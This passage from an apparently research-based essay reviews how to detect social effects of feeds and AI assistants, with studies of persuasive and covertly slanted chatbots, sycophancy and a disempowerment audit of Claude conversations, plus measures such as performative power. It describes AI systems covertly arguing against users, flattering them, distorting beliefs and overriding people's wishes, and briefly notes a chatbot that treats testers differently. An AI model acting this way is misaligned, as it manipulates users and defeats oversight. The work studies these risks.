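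The college study did not test ranking, because Facebook in those years had profiles and friend lists but no feed of content. It would also miss any influence that crossed from one college to another. Researchers can use this design only while some communities still lack access to the platform, and no comparison group was left once every college had Facebook.

Other studies of staggered expansion have examined collective outcomes. Braghieri and colleagues cite research linking the spread of Facebook and the Russian platform VK to more protests, and the spread of VK and Twitter to more hate crimes. These studies also concern access to social media as a whole, but they show that researchers can look for effects on society without asking individual users about their attitudes.

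### Long-term holdouts

A long-term holdout is a group of users whom a company keeps off a feature for months or years to measure the feature's lasting effects. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of all users on the chronological feed. That group had nearly 2 million daily active accounts.

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used this group to measure whose tweets the ranking spread. The study covered April to August 2020 and compared the group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. If a party's tweets reached twice as large a share of the users with the ranked feed as of those without it, the study counted this as 100% amplification.

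The ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing party in six of the seven countries studied. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. There was no significant difference in Germany. The ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, contrary to the common belief that feeds amplify extreme politics more.

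A holdout of this kind has a great advantage over the experiments on Facebook and X. Its members had never used the ranked feed, so that feed had not directly shaped their tastes. If Twitter had surveyed 20,000 people in each group after four years, it could have detected a difference of 0.028 SD between the groups' attitudes. But Huszár and colleagues measured only which tweets people saw.

But the other 99% of users could still have the ranked feed, so the holdout barely changed the average exposure. In the model, it would measure the 0.03 however long it ran. It could show whether a personal effect accumulates over years, but not how large the shared effect is. Huszár and colleagues acknowledge that the chronological group saw tweets passed on by people with ranked feeds, and that their figures therefore probably understate the effect of personalization.

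The holdout has other weaknesses. Twitter used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment kept changing. If a ranked feed keeps people on the platform who would otherwise have quit, the users still active after four years may no longer be comparable between the two groups.

### Do trends in other countries clear the feeds?

A comparison between countries can include everything within each one, from friends' posts to national newspapers. It also provides the strongest argument against a large shared effect. If feeds polarize whole societies, polarization should have risen wherever people use them, and the rise should not have started before feeds existed.

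In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2024), Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro combined 149 surveys from 12 wealthy democracies. In 1978, Americans rated their own party 27.4 degrees warmer than the other, and by 2020 the gap had more than doubled to 56.3. Over the whole period, polarization rose less in five other countries and fell in six. Growth in a country's online news was not significantly related to growth in its polarization. In a 2020 draft covering nine countries, Boxell and colleagues concluded that causes more distinctive to the United States fit the pattern better than causes common to all nine countries. They suggested cable news, racial divisions and changes in who supports each party.

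This is good evidence that feeds did not cause most of the American increase. It is weaker evidence against a moderate effect, because trends over four decades mix the years before and after feeds. Boxell and colleagues also estimated separate trends for the periods before and after 2000:

| Country | Change per decade before 2000 (degrees) | Change per decade after 2000 (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
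| United States | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| France | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| Canada | −0.1 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −2.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −4.7 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −2.0 | −0.1 |
| Norway | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −4.6 | −2.4 |

In every country except Switzerland, the trend in polarization was higher after 2000 than before. The change was statistically significant only in the United States and Sweden, so in most countries it could be due to chance. But we would expect this pattern if something had pushed polarization up almost everywhere, on top of different national trends.

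The two-part model gives a rough idea of how large that push might be. On the American scale, 0.23 SD is about 6 degrees. Spread over 15 years, it would add about 4 degrees per decade, which matches the increase in the median country's trend. The data are therefore consistent with an effect of this size. They are much harder to reconcile with an effect as large as the whole American increase, because something else would have had to cancel nearly all of it in countries such as Norway and Australia.

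The timing doesn't point to feeds in particular. The split is at 2000, but Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006 and Twitter began ranking tweets only in 2016. Cable news, the wider internet and the 2008 financial crisis all fall in the same period. Many of the trends also rest on only three to seven surveys since 2000, some with different questions.

With so few countries to compare, the choice of data and method can change which explanation fits. Boxell and colleagues found that polarization rose most where the parties' politicians had also moved apart. Gidron, Adams and Horne found no consistent evidence for this in their own comparison, but they did find more polarization where unemployment was higher.

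Defenders of the shared-effect theory could reply that feeds polarize only some societies, such as those with two dominant parties and partisan television. That may be true, but the explanation could be made to fit almost any pattern of national trends after the fact. To test it, they would have to predict in which countries a change in ranking would have a large effect, then compare places that get the change early with similar places that get it late.

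## Would more capable AI leave clearer traces?

A feed can only choose among posts that already exist. If a company wanted its feed to turn users against rent control, it would have to find suitable posts and hope that people read them. An AI assistant could write an argument for one particular user, answer the user's objections and bring up the subject again a week later. With access to the user's email, it could also write to the city council.

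If a more capable AI changes people more than a feed does, its effects should be easier to detect in an experiment. But it could also take over decisions without changing anyone's opinions, and the experiments on feeds mostly measured opinions.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after a model tried to persuade them. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

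Model size mattered less than later training. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 1.6 percentage points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in later training were 3.5 points apart.

One of the training methods works much like a feed algorithm. The researchers trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted change. Unlike a feed, the chatbot wrote the candidates itself and chose them for persuasion instead of engagement. The method raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o.

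Information about users, such as their age, party and reasons for their view, added surprisingly little, an average of 0.43 points. This is the closest evidence on assistants that remember their users, though a few personal details are a poor substitute for years of conversations.

Models were most persuasive when told to give facts and evidence. They shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. The claims didn't have to be true, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

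### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues, whose follow-up after ten months showed how much of an AI's effect fades, also compared AI with skilled people. Participants had text conversations about British policy without being told whether their partner was human:

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
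| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters had picked the issues themselves and prepared for about eight hours. After practicing against the AI that had beaten them, they still trailed it by 4.1 points. AI also outperformed professional fundraisers when participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

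AI seems to win by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters.

The most persuasive AI in these experiments was therefore also the easiest to notice, at least for someone reading the transcripts. But the people it persuaded were about as likely to feel that it had made things up when few of its claims were false as when many were.

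Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found something similar with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. Chatbots could argue them into it as well as out of it. People rated the chatbot as more informative, and trusted AI more, when it had argued for the theory than when it had argued against it. A later correction reversed the shift toward the theory, but someone first has to know that a correction is needed.

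### Getting people to listen

Participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that outside the laboratory, getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of that size would hardly transform politics.

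*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) looked for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found none. One campaign used chatbots to text voters and reported that only 1.7% replied. Even if everyone who replied had shifted by the 13 points seen in the laboratory, the average shift among all the voters it texted would have been about 0.2 points.

Tadepalli's other main argument is weaker. Republican groups bought about 90% of the AI-generated ads, and Democrats still beat their polls in key races by around four points. But polls can be wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads.

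People give their attention to an assistant they already use, so we can't infer much about what such an assistant could do from the trouble campaigns have reaching voters.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert AI persuasion with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

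The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

Velez and his coauthors conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open debate. That is a fair reading of the results for a single policy over eight weeks. It also agrees with *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which found that models changed minds when told to argue for a side but had no detectable effect in ordinary informational conversations.

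The results are less reassuring about detection. By the sample-size formula given earlier, an experiment without a baseline survey needs about 120 people per group to detect the effect of the open conversation, and 13,600 to detect that of the covert one. The actual experiment was probably too small to measure the covert effect well. If it had three equal groups and a baseline correlation of 0.8, its minimum detectable effect would be about 0.07 SD, twice the estimate of 0.034 SD. The true covert effect could then be zero or more than double the estimate.

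A small average effect can also result from large effects on a few people. If the policy came up with only one user in ten, the effect on those users would average 0.34 SD, almost as large as the effect of an open conversation. If a chatbot slanted its answers on 100 such subjects, the average user would encounter about ten of them. But the average may instead be small because the policy came up often and the covert arguments were weak, in which case adding subjects would matter much less.

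The comparison also depends on when researchers measure. If the covert influence kept adding up at the same rate, it would match the open conversation's initial effect after about 20 months. By then, the effect of the open conversation would have faded. If 14% of it remained after ten months, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg's team, it would be down to 0.05 SD. But the covert effect may fade just as fast.

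An opinion poll could miss even strong influence of this kind. The chatbot argued against each user's view, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, and the national average might not move.

The chatbot's own answers would be a much clearer trace. A tester could pose as a supporter of the policy, ask both chatbots about it and see which one argued back. This doesn't require measuring anyone's opinion, but it works only if the tester asks about the right subject and the chatbot treats testers like other users.

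### Signs of disempowerment in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is an observational study of 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, and two others co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" defines people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions don't fit their values. If someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, an assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above nature, or write a public comment in their name that doesn't reflect their views.

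A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are. The researchers therefore rated each conversation for its potential to disempower, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe:

| Potential for | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot |
| Distorted value judgments | The user says they trust only the AI's ethical guidance |
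| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. More than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because the two would count as agreeing even if the human rated a conversation "moderate" and the model rated it "severe".

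Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations a day. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but fewer than 1% of those about software.

These figures measure the potential for disempowerment, not whether it occurred. A patient who follows a doctor's advice gives the doctor a chance to disempower them, but usually comes to no harm. The same may be true of most users who ask Claude what to do.

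The researchers did find some signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, such as by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message the AI had drafted, which they later regretted. Both figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret following advice don't always tell the chatbot.

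### A rise that nobody can explain

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues instead studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the rise took several months, so the release can't be the whole explanation. A shift toward personal topics doesn't fully explain it either, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or people with technical complaints may have stopped leaving ratings as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, so personal conversations made up more of the sample.

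The study covered a year and detected a change, but without a randomized comparison it couldn't identify the cause. Most experiments on feeds have the opposite weakness.

### Satisfied users

Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Among the cases of apparent harm, ratings depended on whether users had noticed the harm. Users who had acted against their values gave unusually low ratings, while those who had adopted false beliefs gave unusually high ones. Complaints would therefore reveal the first problem but not the second, which would look like a success to a company tracking user satisfaction.

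This matters more if companies train their models on such ratings. In the early 2020s, developers refined assistants mainly with human feedback. They trained a preference model to predict which answers people would like, then trained the assistant to score well with it. In 2023, an earlier study led by Sharma found that this could encourage sycophancy, in which a model flatters or agrees with users at the expense of accuracy. The feedback loop is the same as in a recommender feed, except that the system is trained to win approval instead of clicks.

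That method is now only part of the process, because companies also use training material based on written principles for how a model should behave. Sharma and colleagues tested a recent preference model on 360 prompts they designed to draw out disempowering answers. Picking the answers that the model scored highest made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common, which is better than the raw ratings would suggest.

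### Acting differently without thinking differently

Most of these studies look for changes in what people believe, but AI advice can change behavior with little change in understanding. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and gave a random group up to five minutes with an AI assistant to talk about inflation and their finances. The assistant generally advised people to spend less. Its advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but it hardly changed their understanding of economics or their explanations for inflation.

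Someone who measured only beliefs would have concluded that the conversations did almost nothing. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) offers similar evidence. The conversations it studied had sizable effects on political behavior, and according to Hackenburg's team, that research shows that effects on attitudes and on behavior can be uncorrelated.

People may welcome such advice, and following it isn't a loss of control if it serves their goals. But an assistant that makes decisions for its users could shape what they do without having to persuade them.

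### Losing influence because nobody needs you

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual disempowerment in which people could lose most of their influence without changing either their beliefs or their behavior toward AI.

People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and also without trying, because institutions depend on them. Wages make up about 60% of American economic output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. For example, companies produce coffee without anyone campaigning for it, because workers want coffee and earn money to buy it.

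If AI does most work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose out to those that don't. Most income then no longer goes to workers, who lose their power as consumers and their ability to strike. A state that gets its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what its citizens want.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. If it neglects a region with a tenth of the population until everyone there leaves the country, it loses about 8% of its revenue. If those taxes provide only 20% of revenue, the same neglect costs it about 2%. The government then has a much weaker financial reason to look after the region, even though the people there hold the same opinions and vote the same way in both cases.

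Sharma and colleagues suggest that before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI assistants will compete with people working alone. If those teams are more efficient but their members mostly approve what the AI proposes, the economy could drift away from human values while people still hold all the jobs.

The argument is weakest in assuming that institutions' good behavior depends heavily on needing people. Voters can still remove a government that doesn't need their taxes, as long as it continues to hold fair elections. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of this dependence is hard to recognize because nobody has ever seen institutions without it. The lack of such a case also makes the theory hard to test in advance. The argument also requires AI to replace people in nearly all kinds of work, because workers who remained essential would keep some leverage.

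### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out society's response. In his reading, the many feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe all make the problem worse, and society slides toward disaster "without meaningful opposition". He considers this historically implausible because people have often resisted or redirected new technologies. He borrows the image of technology as an open door that people can decide not to walk through.

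Jedlička lists several social mechanisms that could change the course of events. People may organize against AI or in its defense. Countries may adopt it at different speeds. People may become attached to AI systems, or rebel when they feel pressured to use them. Expectations can also affect events, just as a rumor that a bank will fail can make it fail. Jedlička therefore thinks that the greatest upheaval might come before AI can replace people, because people expect to be replaced. He calls this a "social singularity".

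This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that people will keep their influence. Some of Jedlička's mechanisms could speed up the loss, such as attachment to AI and the way early choices become hard to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues also anticipate part of his objection, arguing that companies that profit from replacing people will use their money to influence the politicians and the public who might stop them. Competition also makes AI harder to refuse, since a company that doesn't adopt it may lose customers to one that does.

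A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so resistance is most effective before AI has replaced them, when the losses are also hardest to see. If opposition grows only once the losses are obvious, people may have little leverage left. If people expect the losses and resist earlier, Jedlička's view becomes much more plausible.

### Which findings about feeds carry over

Detecting a chatbot's effect involves the same arithmetic. The covert chatbot's estimated effect was about as large as the average effect of the new rankings that Stray's team tested, so it is just as hard to detect. In both cases, researchers changed something people were using for other reasons.

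Spillovers would also occur with more capable AI, and could be larger. If an assistant advised 100 million people to spend less, shops would lose income and lay off staff, including people who had never used AI. An experiment with 4,000 people, like Gorodnichenko and Heil's, could not measure these effects.

Asking users how a system has influenced them is no more reliable for chatbots than for feeds, because many Claude users who had come to believe something false were happy with the conversation.

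Finding a baseline is harder for chatbots than for feeds because chatbots have no equivalent of the chronological feed, no version with the influence taken out. Velez's team compared a slanted chatbot with an ordinary one, which measures the effect of the slant but not any influence the two chatbots share. To measure that shared influence, researchers would have to compare people who use an assistant with people who don't, and, as with quitting Facebook, the result would depend on what the non-users did instead.

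The small effects found in experiments on feeds do not carry over to more capable AI. A single open conversation with a chatbot shifted people's views about ten times as far as months on a new feed, though much of that effect probably fades. Null results for polarization are even weaker evidence about whether AI is replacing people, because a worker whose employer no longer needs her may feel as warmly toward each political party as she did before.

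## What should a test for disempowerment measure?

Most of the experiments on feeds measured what people believe or feel, which may stay the same while people lose influence. Several other measures are more direct. One is performative power, which is how far a company could move people's behavior by changing its algorithm. In a reversal test, researchers take a system away and see whether people go back to how they were. In a responsiveness test, they change what people ask for and see whether outcomes follow. They can also track statistics for a whole society, such as the share of national income that goes to workers.

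| Measurement | What it would show | Data needed | Possible false alarm | Loss it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performative power | How far a company could move people | Experiments that change the algorithm | People trust a service because it is good | Many companies each have a little power |
| Reversal test | Whether changes outlast the system | Records from before, during and after use | People keep a change they like | The change came before the first record |
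| Responsiveness test | Whether outcomes follow wishes | Varied requests and their results | An institution is right to refuse | The system has shaped the wishes |
| Society-wide indicators | Whether people's role is shrinking | Statistics over many years | The indicator moves for other reasons | People keep their role only on paper |

### Performative power

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, start from all the algorithms a company could switch to. For each one, they consider how far every person's behavior would move from where it is now, and average those distances. Performative power is the largest of these averages:

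P = max over f of (1/n) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here n is the number of people, z(u) is what person u does now, and z_f(u) is what u would do under algorithm f. The investigator chooses how to measure the distance, for example in minutes of viewing. E is the expected value, which averages over random variation.

Suppose a video site has four users and two alternative algorithms:

| Minutes of football videos a day | Ann | Bob | Cem | Dee | Average distance moved | Change in the average |
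|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current algorithm | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | | |
| Algorithm A | 12 | 22 | 32 | 42 | 2 | +2 |
| Algorithm B | 15 | 15 | 35 | 35 | 5 | 0 |

The site's performative power is 5 minutes, because algorithm B moves people furthest. But an experiment that compared group averages would find only the 2-minute effect of A and no effect of B, because B moves two people up and two down. Experiments therefore usually give a minimum for performative power. Testing more algorithms can raise that minimum but never lower it.

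To apply a measured effect to everyone, Hardt and colleagues also have to assume that what one viewer sees does not affect what another watches. If it does, the estimate may be too high or too low.

Performative power, P, also limits how much a company can gain by steering people. Hardt and colleagues distinguish learning, or predicting people as they are, from steering, or changing people so that the predictions come true. They prove that steering can reduce a company's prediction error by at most 4 × L × P, where L is how sharply the error responds to changes in people's data. If P is close to zero, Russell's strategy of making users more predictable can barely reduce the error. A large P doesn't guarantee that the strategy would work, because the result gives only an upper limit.

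### How much power does Google have over clicks?

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power on a real platform. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared. Over five months, 85 people used it for their everyday searches and made about 57,000 clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

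For each search, the extension randomly chose whether to change the page and how. The top result received 43% of clicks in Google's own order and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. It lost more than half its clicks when moved down two places. The largest loss, 66%, came from combining a one-place drop with the ads and shopping boxes that Google puts on some pages. That figure is based on the roughly 3% of searches that had a shopping box.

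If people clicked only according to fixed preferences, the order would make no difference. The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the exact figures may not hold for the public. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a two-place drop.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues then estimated how much of a rival shopping site's traffic Google could redirect. They assumed that 80% of the site's visitors came through Google, and that 70% of those came when the site was among the top two results. If a layout change reduced the site's clicks in those positions by an average of 53%, Google could redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic.

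This figure describes what Google could do, and would be the same if Google had never used its position unfairly. The Commission also relied on what Google had done when it fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017. An update had pushed rival shopping services down the results and given Google's own service a prominent place.

High performative power can be a sign of quality. Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when the extension moved it there, which suggests that Google's order reflects relevance. People who have learned that the first result is usually the best will click on it without much thought. The measure is therefore more useful for identifying companies worth watching than for identifying harm.

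It could also miss power that is spread across an industry. Hardt and colleagues consider a model in which each user picks one of several identical companies at random. With 20 companies, each has a twentieth of the power a monopoly would have. If they all collude, together they have as much power as the monopoly. They would move people just as far if competition led them all to make the same change without colluding. Gradual disempowerment is supposed to happen in roughly this way, so testing one company at a time would be a poor way to detect it.

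### Taking the system away

Performative power concerns what might happen, while a reversal test can show what a system has already done. The test needs a record from before people used the system and a comparison group that never used it. On X, switching the algorithm off changed little, even though switching it on had moved opinions. Without data from before the algorithm was switched on, researchers could not have told whether it had no effect or a lasting one.

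Reversal tests can measure abilities as well as opinions. Liu, Christian and colleagues ran randomized experiments with 1,222 people for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with a chatbot that had been given the answers, and the other group worked alone. The researchers then took the chatbot away without warning. People who had used it solved 57% of the three final problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for those who had worked alone.

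Part of this gap may have been an artifact of how the researchers screened participants. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass by copying its answers. In the second experiment, the researchers therefore tested everyone before introducing the chatbot. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

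Even the smaller gap may reflect learning that the chatbot prevented rather than a skill that people lost, because the control group had just practiced on 11 problems. The final test also came right after the chatbot was removed, so it could not show whether the gap lasts.

Doctors have gone through a longer version of the test. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 bowel examinations before, during and after they used software that points out possible polyps (growths that can turn into cancer). This is how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more:

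| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from before to after in either group, so there was no sign that doctors had lost or gained skill.

An earlier Polish study had found the opposite. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that the study's 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

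The two studies conflict less than they seem. In Poland, the odds of finding a growth fell to 0.69 times their earlier level (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A true ratio of 0.8 would fit both intervals and mean that the chance of finding a growth fell from about 28% to 24%. Neither study randomized who used AI, and they counted slightly different kinds of growth, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible.

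How people use the system may matter more than whether they use it. In the second fraction experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The Norwegian doctors also kept doing the examination themselves. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for hints may have done better because they were more motivated.

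A failed reversal is not always a loss of control, since few people with a calculator mind forgetting how to do long division. The failure matters more when people need the lost skill to notice the system's mistakes or to replace the system.

### Changing what people ask for

Chin and colleagues count the ability to change goals as part of being in control, and a responsiveness test measures whether changing them has any effect. Responsiveness can be defined as the change in an outcome divided by the change in what people want. It is 1 if the outcome changes as much as people's wishes do, and 0 if it doesn't change at all.

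Responsiveness can vanish without anyone changing their mind. Suppose the residents of a town want 30% of its transport budget to go to buses. The council starts using an AI planning system with a target of its own, which also happens to be 30%. Over ten years, the council gives more and more weight to the system:

share for buses = r × residents' wish + (1 − r) × system's target

| Year | Responsiveness (r) | Residents want | Buses get | Buses would get if residents wanted 40% |
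|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 30% | 30% | 35% |
| 10 | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A survey would find the same beliefs every year, and probably the same satisfaction, since residents always get what they want. The budget doesn't change either, but by year 10 the residents have no influence over it. Chin and colleagues would not count the residents as in control, because they would get the outcome they want whatever they did.

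Researchers can look for this by waiting until public opinion changes and checking whether budgets change to match, or by varying what people request. For example, they could randomly assign some neighborhood groups to ask for a bus lane and others to ask for a cycle lane, then compare what gets built. An AI assistant is easier to test, because a tester can give it the same task with different instructions and compare the results.

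AI researchers have a related measure called empowerment, the amount of information a person's actions carry about what happens next. Suppose a resident chooses at random between two bus routes. If the town always runs the chosen route, the resident's empowerment is 1 bit. If the town follows the choice half the time and otherwise flips a coin to pick the route, the route still matches the choice 75% of the time, but empowerment falls to 0.19 bits. If the town ignores the choice, empowerment is zero.

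*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) contrasts empowerment with measures of which outcomes are still reachable. An assistant that helps one person can weaken the influence of someone else nearby while every outcome remains possible, so measures of reachability would not change. Similarly, the town could still spend 40% on buses in year 10, but the residents could no longer make it do so.

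A responsiveness test can raise a false alarm because some institutions are supposed to resist requests. A judge should not change a verdict to suit public opinion, and a doctor should not prescribe antibiotics to everyone who asks. The test makes sense only for decisions that people are entitled to make, and determining which decisions those are is partly a political question.

It can also miss a loss of control if the system shapes the requests. Suppose the planning system decides to spend 40% on buses and first persuades residents to want this. The budget then matches what residents ask for, so the town looks perfectly responsive. Randomly assigned requests would reveal that the system ignores wishes it did not create, but they would not show how far it had changed what residents wanted. Measuring that change requires a record of what they wanted earlier.

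### Indicators for a whole society

Experiments like these can cover only a few decisions at a time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest statistics that could reveal a broader decline:

| Area | Suggested indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labor's share of economic output; AI's share, counted separately from labor and capital; the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI; spending by AI without supervision |
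| Culture | The share of widely consumed content made by AI; how common and how deep relationships with AI are; AI's ability to move people emotionally or create ideologies |
| Politics | The complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security; how well democratic methods still influence outcomes |

They also want to track how power moves between these areas, such as through AI's role in lobbying.

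Few of these indicators come with figures. The best data are for labor's share of American output, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as stable for over a century. That record provides a long baseline for comparison and so far shows no sign of the decline they fear. We would not expect a decline yet, because their argument concerns AI that replaces people in nearly all kinds of work.

Labor's share of income could show a loss that living standards would not. Suppose an economy triples in size while labor's share falls from 60% to 30%. Total wages rise by half, so workers are better off, but their share of the economy halves, which would be relative disempowerment.

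Labor's share of income can still be a misleading indicator. It may fall because of trade or weaker unions, even if AI plays no part, and it may hold steady while employees merely approve what AI proposes. Measuring AI's own share would help, but would first require deciding how to divide the income from, say, an advertisement that a designer made with AI.

For culture, the persuasion experiments already provide some data on what AI can do, and audits of conversations show how some people rely on it. Measuring how much content is made by AI rather than humans is less informative, because a listener may have asked for exactly the song an AI composed, and a human songwriter may be writing a song so that an algorithm will rank it highly.

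Kulveit and colleagues use the complexity of laws to judge whether people can still understand them. But laws were growing more complicated long before AI, and lawmakers can ignore what voters want even in a short law. The effectiveness of democratic methods is closer to what a test should measure, and measuring it amounts to running a responsiveness test on a whole country.

A deeper difficulty is that, as Kulveit and colleagues admit, "we lack external reference points" for how well many of these systems serve people. An engineer can check a bathroom scale with a known weight, but no economy is known to serve people perfectly, so we can't check the real one the same way. Prices, votes and opinion polls all come from within the society being tested, so if AI has changed what people buy and what they think they want, these measures change too.

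To partly replace the missing standard, researchers can compare a country with its own past or with similar countries that adopted AI later. They can also measure responsiveness, meaning whether outcomes change when people's wishes do, which doesn't require agreement on how good those outcomes are. Both approaches would identify a decline more reliably than they would show how well a society serves its people today.

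### Delegation or displacement?

A council that lets AI write its bus timetable may have lost nothing. Sharma and colleagues stress that deferring to AI is not a problem in itself, and Kulveit and colleagues leave open how to tell helpful AI from AI that displaces people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) offer a useful starting point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they write that people who delegate may still hold effective decision rights, be able to replace the system, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement.

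The council can test all of this by overruling the system on one route and checking whether the buses follow the council's decision, or by running the whole network without the system for a week each year. The right to switch is of little use if everyone who could write a timetable has retired, and a week without the system would show whether that has happened.

Counting how often staff overrule the system is less helpful. If they never do, the timetables may be excellent, or the staff may have stopped reading them. The council could find out which by putting deliberate mistakes in some proposals and counting how many the staff catch.

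Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, describes how checking can fade away. A driver starts using an app for directions and finds that it is usually right. A year later, the driver follows every turn and could not work out the route alone. The driver's goals haven't changed. What has grown is reliance, which Oberman defines as the share of behavior that follows the advice:

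next reliance = (1 − d) × reliance + c × (1 − reliance)

Here c is how strongly the advice builds reliance, and d is how quickly reliance fades. With c at 4% a week and d at 1%, a driver who at first never follows the app follows it 4% of the time after one week, 32% after ten weeks and 74% after a year.

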